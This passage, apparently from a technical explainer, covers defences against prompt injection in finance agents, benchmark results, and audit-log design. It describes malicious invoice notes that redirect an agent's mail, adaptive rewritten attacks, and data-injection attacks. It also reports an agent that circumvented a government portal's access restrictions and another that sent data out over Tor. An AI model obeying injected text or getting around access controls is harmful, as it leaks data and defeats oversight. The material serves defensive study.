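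A system can require both rules to be met, or just one of them. *Flowsh* (2026), which describes a command shell for agents, explains that if either is enough, data may go to someone who isn't on the data's list, but only if an attacker can't have influenced the decision to send it. Dana could then have a contract sent to a new lawyer who isn't on the list yet, but a note in an invoice couldn't cause the contract to be sent to someone who isn't on the list.

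Labels spread quickly in an agent. Once a model has read one untrusted note, nobody can say which of its later words the note affected, so everything it writes has to count as untrusted. Fides avoids this by keeping the note away from the main model:

1. The invoice tool returns the note, and Fides stores it as a variable. The main model receives only the variable's name.
2. If the main model needs to know whether the customer disputes the amount, it sends that question and the variable to a second model, which has no tools.
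3. The second model must answer yes or no. A policy may accept this single bit from an untrusted source, because it is too small to hold an instruction.

A malicious note can still make the second model give a wrong answer, so Dana's summary might wrongly state that no invoice is disputed. But the note can't make the main model write to a stranger.

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, separates the two models more strictly. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends it, CaMeL's planning model writes a short program from the user's request before the model receives anything untrusted. A second model extracts values such as amounts and addresses, and an interpreter runs the program. The interpreter records each value's source and who may read it, and checks a policy before every tool call. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives the example of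 hidden text that changes a recipient's address. The interpreter records that the address came from retrieved content, so a policy can block sending anything there.

Neither system solves the salary case. Dana is on the list of readers for both totals, so she may also read anything the assistant derives from them, including the 92,000. The method treats a combination as no more sensitive than its parts. Costa and colleagues also limit their guarantee to data that goes directly into a call. An outsider may still learn something from which calls the agent makes. If the assistant sends a polite reminder to customers in good standing and a stern one to those with a poor credit rating, a customer can guess its rating from the tone. To prevent this completely, a system would have to block nearly every call that outsiders can see after the agent had read anything secret, which Costa and colleagues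 consider too restrictive.

### Rules on arguments and limits on quantity

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) limits the arguments of each tool call instead of following the data. Before the agent reads anything, a language model turns the user's request into rules. For Dana, the rules might allow reading northern invoices and sending mail to her manager's address. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, so it would block the email to the stranger.

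An agent often learns during the task that it needs something else, and the model can then propose new rules. This is risky, because by that point it may have read a malicious note. A solver therefore compares the old policy *P* with the new policy *P*′. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that *P* allows, the new policy takes effect automatically only when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Any other change needs approval. If the note leads the model to add the stranger's address, the solver reports that the new policy is wider. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6% of changes needed approval, so a reviewer would see far fewer prompts than if every call needed approval.

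Progent checks the recipient of a message but not where its text came from. If the task allows mail to Meridian, a note from Meridian could still get the agent to email Orbis's bank details there. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs, or one that only changes what the agent tells its user. A company could combine Progent's rules with labels, since they check different things.

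Query budgets limit how much data an agent can retrieve. Dana's task needs 400 invoices, so a budget of 450 would leave room for a few older ones and would stop a bulk export like the theft through Drift. It wouldn't protect one customer's bank details, or the salary, because two totals are enough to reveal the salary.

The payroll system could instead add a random error to each total. If each error is at most 5,000 in either direction, the difference between two totals can be wrong by up to 10,000, and Dana would learn only that the new colleague earns between 82,000 and 102,000. The system would still need a budget, because someone who asks the same question many times can average out the errors. A statistics office can often publish slightly inaccurate totals, but a finance department usually needs figures that match its accounts.

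### Results on AgentDojo

The usual test for these defences is AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and Slack. It pairs 97 ordinary tasks with attackers' goals. *SecOPD* (2026) counts 949 such pairs and lists three measures: how often the agent completes the user's task when not under attack, how often it does so when under attack, and how often the attacker succeeds.

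Costa and colleagues tested Fides with GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Without any defence, 152 attacks succeeded. With the label rules on, none did, even for a basic agent that didn't hide anything from its model. They had labelled as untrusted every field that AgentDojo's attacks use, so the result shows that the rules work when the labels are right, not that a company would choose the right labels. The rules also cost a lot of completed tasks, even when there was no attack:

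| Environment | Basic agent without rules | Basic agent with rules | Fides with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted data recovered part of the loss everywhere except in travel, where GPT-4o struggled to use the variables. A stronger model, o1, raised the travel figure for Fides from 41% to 68%. Better models won't fix all the failures, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules are meant to prevent.

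Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on completed tasks. In this test, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every wider policy to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies, no attack succeeded.

### Harder tasks and adaptive attackers

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that AgentDojo is too easy on defences. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something, so a defence can score well by holding the agent to its first plan. AgentDojo's data also contains few helpful instructions, such as a checkout page that tells the customer to log in first, so a defence loses little by ignoring every instruction it finds. AgentDyn has 60 tasks, all of which require replanning and include helpful instructions. They take 7.1 steps on average, compared with about 3.5 in AgentDojo.

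CaMeL completed far fewer of these tasks because it depends on its initial plan. Progent also did much worse, since accurate rules are harder to write for a larger set of tools. Li and colleagues conclude that almost all the defences they tested were either too weak or too restrictive for real use. Dana's task has some of the same difficulty, because a credit note may lead the assistant to an unexpected invoice.

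AgentDojo's attacks are also fixed texts, while a real attacker can adapt. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite each attack over six rounds, with no feedback except whether earlier attempts had succeeded. A filter that had stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini let 28% of the rewritten ones through, and Progent let through 7.7%. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* gives a more favourable account, in which CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with comparable task performance. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), the loss in task completion should shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

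Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeed more often when the user's request is vague. With GPT-4o-mini, no defence and the fixed attacks, the attacker succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user let the content the agent read, such as a to-do list, determine what it did. The rates for more specific requests were 63.9% and 43.3%. "Summarise the overdue invoices" is therefore a safer request than "deal with the overdue invoices".

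Two other studies from 2026 offer qualified support for enforcement outside the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested one such defence, and the attack success rate stayed low when the attacker adapted, at 2.6% compared with 4.2% before. The paper contrasts this with earlier work that broke defences inside the model more than 90% of the time, but the setups differed and this experiment was small. Developers now use adaptive tests too. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a report on a model that runs on personal devices, describes a version of AgentDojo in which an attacking model gets up to six attempts.

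*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks that are more worrying for Dana because they corrupt facts instead of planting instructions. For example, a false account number on an invoice could end up in a payment reminder even if the assistant used only permitted tools and wrote only to permitted recipients. In tests with GPT-5.2, these attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time without added defences, 22.2% with Progent and 23.1% with CaMeL's normal policies. CaMeL's strict mode, which also tracks how data influences the program's choices, stopped all of them. The paper warns that complete policies are much harder to write for real systems than for a test.

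All these benchmarks test whether an attacker reaches a goal, so they don't measure the salary case. Surapani and colleagues list detecting such inferences among the things a future benchmark should test.

### The task's history as evidence

Authorizing each operation therefore requires a record of the task's earlier operations, which was one of the things sessions provided. MCP no longer has sessions, so one copy of the server may release the bank details and another may receive the mail call. The company has to keep the record in a shared store so that the second copy can check what the first released. The record is stored under a task identifier and the user's identity from the verified token. If reading and updating it take five milliseconds each, this adds 0.4 seconds to Dana's 40 calls.

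In a session, the earlier approval is itself the reason to permit the next request. With a task record, the decision point uses earlier events only as evidence, along with current facts. If Dana loses access to the northern region at minute 5, her 17 permitted calls don't entitle the assistant to an eighteenth. They can only count against a later request, as reading the bank details did, or show that Dana has confirmed a particular step.

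A simple field for the whole task can't distinguish the reminder to Meridian from the theft. Tallam points to PCAS, a research system that records in a graph which results and messages led to each call. PCAS raised agents' compliance with policies from 48% to 93%. A rule could use such a graph to permit an email that depends only on Dana's request and Meridian's invoice, and deny one that depends on a stranger's note.

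The company also has to decide how long to keep the history. If it disappears when the task closes at minute 12, an assistant that remembers past conversations could read bank details in one task and mail them in the next. The assistant's saved notes therefore have to keep their labels. If the assistant hands the mail to a helper agent, the helper has to use the same history. For the salaries, one task is too short, because Dana could ask for one total in March and the other in April. The payroll system has to keep a history of every total it has released, no matter who asked, for as long as those salaries stay current.

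The enforcement points must write these records themselves. If the assistant could edit its own history, it could follow an instruction in an invoice to set "readRestricted" back to false before sending the mail.

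## Audit records that trace a request to a person and a policy

A decision point can use a task's history to choose what to permit next. People also need that history, often weeks later, so the company has to keep audit records, which show who did what, for whom, and under which decision.

### Who read invoice 7731?

Suppose Dana's assistant starts work at 09:00 and her manager withdraws her access to the northern region at 09:05. Two weeks later, a northern customer complains that someone has leaked the terms of invoice 7731. An investigator wants to know who read the invoice, for whom, and why the system allowed it.

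If the company authorizes by session and its MCP server uses a shared account, she has two lines to work with:

```
09:00:00  token issued  user=dana  scope=invoices:read,mail:send
09:05:06  invoice read  account=finance-mcp  invoice=7731
```

Everyone who uses the MCP server reads invoices through "finance-mcp", so the second line could belong to any of them. If nobody else held a token at the time, it probably belongs to Dana, but the investigator still can't tell what the request was for. The only reason she can give for the read is the token's invoice scope, which covers every invoice in the company. She also can't explain why the read succeeded six seconds after Dana lost access.

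With per-operation records, she searches for 7731 and finds an entry with Dana as the user, the assistant as the agent and the overdue summary as the task. The entry also lists the facts behind the decision, including Dana's regions, which the decision point had copied from the personnel directory at 09:04:59. The decision point keeps each copy for 30 seconds, so it was still using this one at 09:05:06 and the read succeeded. The policy worked as written, and Dana did nothing wrong.

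The server should save its decision before it releases any data, and add the outcome afterwards. If it releases an invoice and then crashes before saving the record, nobody can trace the read. When the decision is saved first, an entry with a permit and no outcome means that the read may have happened, and the investigator has to assume it did.

### A denied request in full

At 09:04:12, the assistant had asked for invoice 2210. A malicious note had led the model to describe this invoice as northern, but it is southern, and the policy denied the request. The complete record might look like this:

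```
{
  "record_id": "20261201-000143",
  "time": "2026-12-01T09:04:12.318Z",
  "trace_id": "7d3e91c05ab8426f9e1407b2c6d85af3",
  "user": "dana",
  "agent": "finance-assistant",
  "delegation_chain": [
    { "from": "dana", "to": "finance-assistant" },
    { "from": "finance-assistant", "to": "finance-mcp" }
  ],
  "task": "task-77",
  "action": "readInvoice",
  "object": "invoice-2210",
  "arguments": {
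    "number": "2210",
    "region": "north",
    "purpose": "[redacted]"
  },
  "attributes": {
    "user.team": "finance",
    "user.regions": ["north", "south", "east"],
    "user.regions.copied_at": "2026-12-01T09:03:59Z",
    "invoice.region": "south",
    "task.region": "north",
    "task.open": true
  },
  "policy_version": "invoices-18",
  "matching_policies": [],
  "decision": "deny",
  "outcome": "not released"
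}
```

Most of these fields appear in the minimum record that Nwodo and Garg propose for MCP servers. They want the record to include the whole delegation chain instead of a single "actor" field, because a reviewer who sees only one name can't check a decision that depended on several parties.

The record stores the arguments, which the model wrote, separately from the attributes, which the company's own systems supplied. Here the regions in the two differ, which suggests that the model made a mistake or that something it read misled it. An investigator would miss this if the record contained only the word "deny". The server redacts the purpose because it is free text that the model wrote and could contain anything from an earlier invoice.

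"matching_policies" is empty because Cedar denies by default. No rule forbade the request, so the record can't name one. The investigator can instead run the decision again with the saved values:

*f*₁₈(*s*, *o*, *a*, *e*) = deny

where *f*₁₈ is version 18 of the policy. She will find that the invoice's region doesn't match the task's. This works only if the company has kept the text of version 18 and the record holds the attribute values themselves. A link to Dana's entry in the personnel directory would lead to her current regions, which have changed since.

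*Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI Agent* (Goli, 2026) recommends that the policy layer make and record the authorization decision, rather than leaving either task to the model's reasoning. The company can save the model's explanation of why it requested invoice 2210, but only as an unreliable account.

Nwodo and Garg add two fields that this request didn't need. If the assistant uses a handle such as "qry_7f3a", the record should include the handle, its owner and the result of the ownership check, because otherwise nobody can tell proper use from a forged handle. If the data can change, the record should identify the version the agent read, because somebody may have corrected invoice 7731 between the read and the investigation.

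A call that fetches ten invoices needs ten audit records, or one record with a decision for each invoice. If the server stores only "page 3 of qry_7f3a", a search for invoice 7731 will find nothing.

### Joining records without a session

The assistant's application, the gateway, the decision point and the invoicing service each write their own records. MCP no longer has a session identifier to group these records, so they need another shared value.

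W3C Trace Context, a web standard, provides one. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol documents how to send it in the "_meta" part of each request:

```
"_meta": {
  "traceparent":
    "00-7d3e91c05ab8426f9e1407b2c6d85af3-b19c40e27fa6358d-01"
}
```

The value contains a format version, the trace identifier, an identifier for the step that made the call, and flags. Each component passes the trace identifier on unchanged but replaces the step identifier with its own before it calls the next component. An investigator can therefore work out which step called which, even if the machines' clocks differ by a few seconds.

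If every component copies the trace identifier into its audit records, one search collects the story of invoice 7731:

| Written by | Time | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's application | 09:00:00 | Dana's request and the opening of task 77 |
| Gateway | 09:05:06.004 | The call to the invoice tool, allowed |
| Decision point | 09:05:06.021 | Permit under version 18, with regions copied at 09:04:59 |
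| Invoicing service | 09:05:06.040 | Invoice 7731 and nine others released |

The trace identifier helps people find records but doesn't prove who made a request. The client sets it, so an attacker can copy Dana's identifier or invent a new one for every call. The user and agent fields therefore have to come from verified credentials. The same MCP revision covers "baggage", which carries an application's own values from service to service. A developer could put Dana's name there, but every later service would receive it, including any outside the company.

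The task identifier is still useful alongside the trace because it links traces that belong to the same task. Dana's 12-minute task fits into one trace, but an assistant that chases invoices for a month will probably produce hundreds.

### Why traces aren't an audit trail

Many companies collect traces with OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard and set of tools for monitoring software. MCP has deprecated its own logging feature and now recommends OpenTelemetry, or plain error output for servers that run as local programs.

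Engineers use traces mainly to find slow or broken components, and they don't need every trace for that. If the company keeps 10% of traces and decides at the start of each one, there is a 90% chance that it keeps no trace data from Dana's 40 calls. Nwodo and Garg point out that traces are also short-lived, so even a trace the company kept may be gone when the customer complains two weeks later. A trace consists of spans, one for each step, and a span records timing and structure. It won't include the policy version or Dana's regions unless a developer adds them.

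The company therefore needs a separate, durable record of every request. It can also send these records through OpenTelemetry, as long as they bypass sampling and are stored for a proper retention period. Nwodo and Garg warn that a logging system built for people may fail under agents' call volume and recommend load-testing it like any other service that has to run at the agents' speed.

### Denials at the gateway

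Suppose a note leads the assistant to call the mail tool at 09:06 and the gateway refuses. The mail service never receives the call, so it can't log it. Unless the gateway logs the refusal, there will be no record of an attempt that may be the first sign of an attack. Together with the denied request for invoice 2210 two minutes earlier, that record would give a security team good reason to check what the assistant had been reading.

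A gateway also rejects callers whose tokens are invalid. It has no verified user in those cases, so it should record the identity as unknown instead of copying a name from the token. Otherwise an outsider could fill Dana's history with requests she had nothing to do with.

Goli argues that an agent shouldn't treat a blocked request as an instruction to find another route. In one case she describes, an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal and opened non-public files on 18 June 2026. The agency responsible, Services Australia, received notice on 10 September, 84 days later. By contrast, when an agent misbehaved during a test at the UK's AI Security Institute, monitoring detected unusual data leaving through the Tor network, and the institute contained the incident within an hour. Records of denials are most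 useful when software monitors them as they arrive and alerts someone to a run of denials.

### Acting on behalf of someone in W3C PROV

An investigator may also have to trace what contributed to a result. Dana's summary depends on several hundred invoices, and a helper agent may have calculated some of its figures. W3C PROV is a standard vocabulary for recording this kind of history. It describes entities, such as an invoice or a summary; activities, such as reading an invoice; and agents, which bear responsibility for activities. PROV also counts people as agents, so Dana and her assistant are both agents.

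In slightly simplified notation, the read of invoice 7731 could be:

```
used(read-7731, invoice-7731)
wasAssociatedWith(read-7731, credit-helper)
actedOnBehalfOf(credit-helper, finance-assistant, read-7731)
actedOnBehalfOf(finance-assistant, dana, read-7731)
wasDerivedFrom(summary-77, invoice-7731)
```

Tracing back from the helper to the assistant and then to Dana reconstructs the delegation chain. Surapani and colleagues observe that recording provenance (where something came from) is therefore the same operation as reconstructing the chain.

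The last item in each "actedOnBehalfOf" line, the activity, is optional in PROV, but it is needed here because the same assistant also works for Raj. Without it, the history would show only that the assistant acts for Dana and for Raj, and a search from invoice 7731 would lead to both of them.

PROV has no built-in relation for "permitted under policy version 18", but a company can record the authorization decision as a separate activity that used version 18 and Dana's list of regions.

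These histories get large quickly, because one task can involve dozens of calls and searches over thousands of documents. Surapani and colleagues mention keeping full provenance for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest. Goli would also record whether an input influenced a decision, but it is more realistic to record what the model had read and when. Software can log that the model received a customer's note before it wrote an email, but nobody can reliably tell whether the note changed the email.

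### Hash chains

Someone who misuses data may also try to change the log. Surapani and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromises an agent could erase the evidence if the log is unprotected. Denying the agent access to the log removes the easiest way to do this, but administrators and anyone who steals their passwords can still reach the log.

A hash function *H* turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing one character of the text produces a completely different fingerprint. In a hash chain, each record *r*ᵢ gets a fingerprint that also depends on the one before it:

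*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ)

If someone changes record 143 from "deny" to "permit", *h*₁₄₃ and all later fingerprints no longer match. The same happens if someone deletes a record from the middle.

An administrator who controls the whole log could change record 143 and recompute every later fingerprint, leaving the chain consistent. To make such changes detectable, the company has to regularly copy the latest fingerprint to a place that the log's administrators can't change, such as a separate department's system or a public ledger. If it does so every hour, anyone can detect a change to records older than the last copy. Someone could still alter newer records, or remove them from the end of the log, without breaking the chain.

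### Merkle trees

Suppose an outside auditor has the final fingerprint of a log with a million records and wants proof that record 143 is in it. With a hash chain, the company would have to supply the 999,857 records that follow, and the auditor would have to recompute all their fingerprints.

A Merkle tree makes this much cheaper. The company hashes each record, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash is left, the root. With four records, the root is

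*H*(*H*(*h*₁, *h*₂), *H*(*h*₃, *h*₄))

where *h*₁ to *h*₄ are now hashes of single records. To prove that the third record is included, the company supplies that record together with *h*₄ and *H*(*h*₁, *h*₂). The auditor computes *h*₃ from the record, combines it with *h*₄, combines the result with the other hash, and compares the outcome with the root.

Each level of the tree adds one hash to the proof, so a log with *n* records needs about log₂ *n* of them. For a million records,

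log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9

so 20 hashes are enough. At 32 bytes each, the proof takes 640 bytes, and the auditor sees no other record. As with a chain, the root has to be somewhere the company can't quietly replace it.

### False records and missing ones

A valid chain or tree shows that nobody has changed a record since the company stored its fingerprint, but not that the record was accurate to begin with. If an MCP server reuses Dana's authorization for later callers, for example, it will write "dana" in their entries too, and every fingerprint will still match.

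Stolen tokens cause the same problem. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, recommends techniques such as DPoP, in which the client also proves with each request that it holds a private key. A thief who has copied only the token can't provide that proof, so a record based on both the token and the proof is better evidence that the request came from Dana's assistant.

A fingerprint also cannot reveal that a record was never written. In 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio described a gap of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. When he asked Copilot to summarise a file, the audit log normally included an entry for that file. When he also told it not to link to the file in its answer, he got the summary but the log had no entry for the file. An employee could therefore read documents through Copilot without leaving the usual record, even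 by accident.

Korman reported the problem in July. By his account, Microsoft rated it "important" and fixed it on its own servers in mid-August, but told him it wouldn't issue a public vulnerability number or notify customers, because they had nothing to install. Customers still had reason to know. A company that had relied on its log for an investigation earlier that year might conclude that nobody had opened a file when Copilot had summarised it. The fix can't restore the missing entries, and a hash chain over the log wouldn't have revealed the gap, because those entries were never written.

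The best defence against missing records is to compare logs from independent systems. If the invoicing service counts 400 invoices released for task 77 and the decision point logged 398 permits, two reads either skipped the check or were not logged by it. The gap in Copilot's audit log would have been easier to notice if the file storage had kept its own count of the files Copilot fetched.

### A signature and an intention

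Some designs have people and agents sign what they delegate. Surapani and colleagues describe the Human Delegation Provenance protocol, which records a person's authorization when a session starts and has each agent add a signed entry when it passes work on. Anyone with the issuer's public key and the session identifier can check these records, even offline.

Security engineers call this non-repudiation, meaning that a party can't credibly deny what it did. Surapani and colleagues distinguish two versions of it. A signature can prove that the holder of Dana's key approved "summarise the northern region's overdue invoices", but not that Dana understood this would open invoice 7731, because a model chose that step and its reasoning left no cryptographic record. They conclude that more cryptography won't solve this. Dana could confirm consequential actions herself, or formal methods might show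 that an action necessarily falls within her instruction.

NIST's August post points out that prompt fatigue weakens such confirmations as evidence. The approval in the log is fairly good evidence that Dana wanted an email sent if she approved only that one that day, but it shows little more than that she clicked if she approved 60 requests that morning at two seconds each. The record should therefore include what the prompt displayed and how long she took to answer.

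### How many companies can trace their agents

Surveys suggest that many companies couldn't answer the investigator's question. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, and Strata, which sells identity software. It found that only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all environments. Surapani and colleagues write that, if the sample is representative, accountability is missing in about three-quarters of deployments. That overstates the finding, because the other 72% could include companies that can trace actions in their production systems but not on their test servers.

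*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, October 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. In the survey, 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems access data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. The article quotes an executive from Illumio, which sells software for containing intrusions, and vendors of such products benefit from worrying results.

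The 49% and the 28% don't show that tracing improved during the year. A company may be able to list every action that "finance-mcp" took without knowing which person was behind any of them. Both figures also rely on what respondents believe about their own systems. The drop from 84% to 49% within one survey suggests that the answers depend heavily on how precise the question is, and a test with a real invoice number might well produce a lower figure than either survey.

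### Logging duties in the EU and the United States

The EU AI Act requires logging for systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace how they operated. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change these periods.

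The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the uses it lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone that date to 2 December 2027, with a date of 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Dana's assistant probably isn't high-risk, since it only summarises invoices for her. It could become high-risk if the company used it to assess individual people's creditworthiness. Surapani and colleagues explain that a system in a listed field can be exempt if it does narrow or preparatory work and doesn't materially influence a decision, but a system that profiles people never is. They also stress that the Act prescribes outcomes, not architectures. It doesn't require per-operation authorization, a delegation chain or a hash chain, and it doesn't list the fields a log must contain, except for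 certain biometric systems. A session log could satisfy Article 12 if it made the system's operation traceable enough for the system's purpose.

In the United States, the security rule under HIPAA, the health privacy law, requires covered organisations to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems with electronic health information, so storing logs that nobody reads isn't enough. The rule applies to healthcare providers, health insurers, data clearinghouses and contractors that handle health data for them. A hospital that used the same assistant as Dana's employer for patients' bills would be covered, but Dana's employer isn't covered merely because a customer attached a doctor's note to an invoice. The rule doesn't specify an agent field or a delegation chain. Surapani and colleagues regard this as a general problem with such requirements, which are written for one application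 and one transaction, while an agent's task may pass through several systems and organisations.

### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST may eventually publish more specific guidance. In February 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercial products, released the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how agents could log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable way, and how to bind those actions to a human authorization. They also proposed tracking the origin of prompts and data so that a policy can take that origin into account.

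The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Identiverse's conference listing for a session on the project. The August blog post drew on those responses, and a second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, followed on 27 October (Booth, 2026).

The practice guide that Booth and colleagues named as the ultimate deliverable hasn't appeared. In November, the project was still listed as "potential" on its NCCoE page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US administration's current term for AI.) The centre has published a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, and it now accepts feedback on a rolling basis.

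Booth and colleagues plan to focus on agents inside an enterprise and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. They also exclude retrieval-augmented generation, so the first results may not cover how to log which contracts and letters a document search returned to Dana's assistant.

### Complete logs and privacy

A complete log of Dana's task would contain her request, the model's intermediate reasoning, every invoice it read and the contents of her token. Surapani and colleagues warn that such a log becomes a high-value target. It would hold copies of invoices, probably under weaker access rules than the invoicing database, and a minute-by-minute account of Dana's work.

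Most investigations don't need the data itself, so the record for invoice 7731 contains the invoice's number and region but not the amount, the customer's name or the bank details. An investigator who needs those can open the invoice under her own permissions, and the invoicing service will log that read too.

Redacting a value is safe but can hide a pattern that an investigator would want to notice, such as the assistant sending mail to the same unknown address in five different tasks. The company can instead replace the address with a fingerprint, so that equal addresses still match. An ordinary hash is a poor choice because anyone can hash a list of likely addresses and compare the results. Four-digit invoice numbers are even easier to recover, since there are only 10,000 of them. A keyed fingerprint such as HMAC prevents this guessing as long as the key stays secret.

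The server can also encrypt sensitive fields separately. An engineer looking into slow calls could then read the times and tool names, but would need a second key and a recorded reason to read the arguments. Surapani and colleagues suggest limiting access by purpose like this and managing how long records are kept. They also mention differential privacy, which adds random error to statistics so that they reveal little about any one person. A company could use it when publishing how often its agents are denied access, but it wouldn't work for the investigator, who needs to identify one person exactly.

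Retention rules can conflict with tamper evidence. If the company deletes the arguments after 90 days, the records no longer match their fingerprints, and an auditor can't distinguish routine deletion from a cover-up. The company can avoid this by encrypting the arguments under a separate key for each record and computing the fingerprints from the encrypted text. After 90 days it destroys the keys. An auditor can still verify the chain and read the decisions, but nobody can recover the arguments, provided the company has also destroyed every backup of the keys.

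Goli would require less evidence from an agent that summarises public documents than from one that moves money or sends messages outside the company. Dana's assistant is somewhere in between. For its reads, the company could keep identifiers, attributes, decisions and invoice numbers for a year, but no other arguments. For an email to an outside address, the company would have good reason to keep the full text, encrypted, because that may be the only way to show later what left the company.
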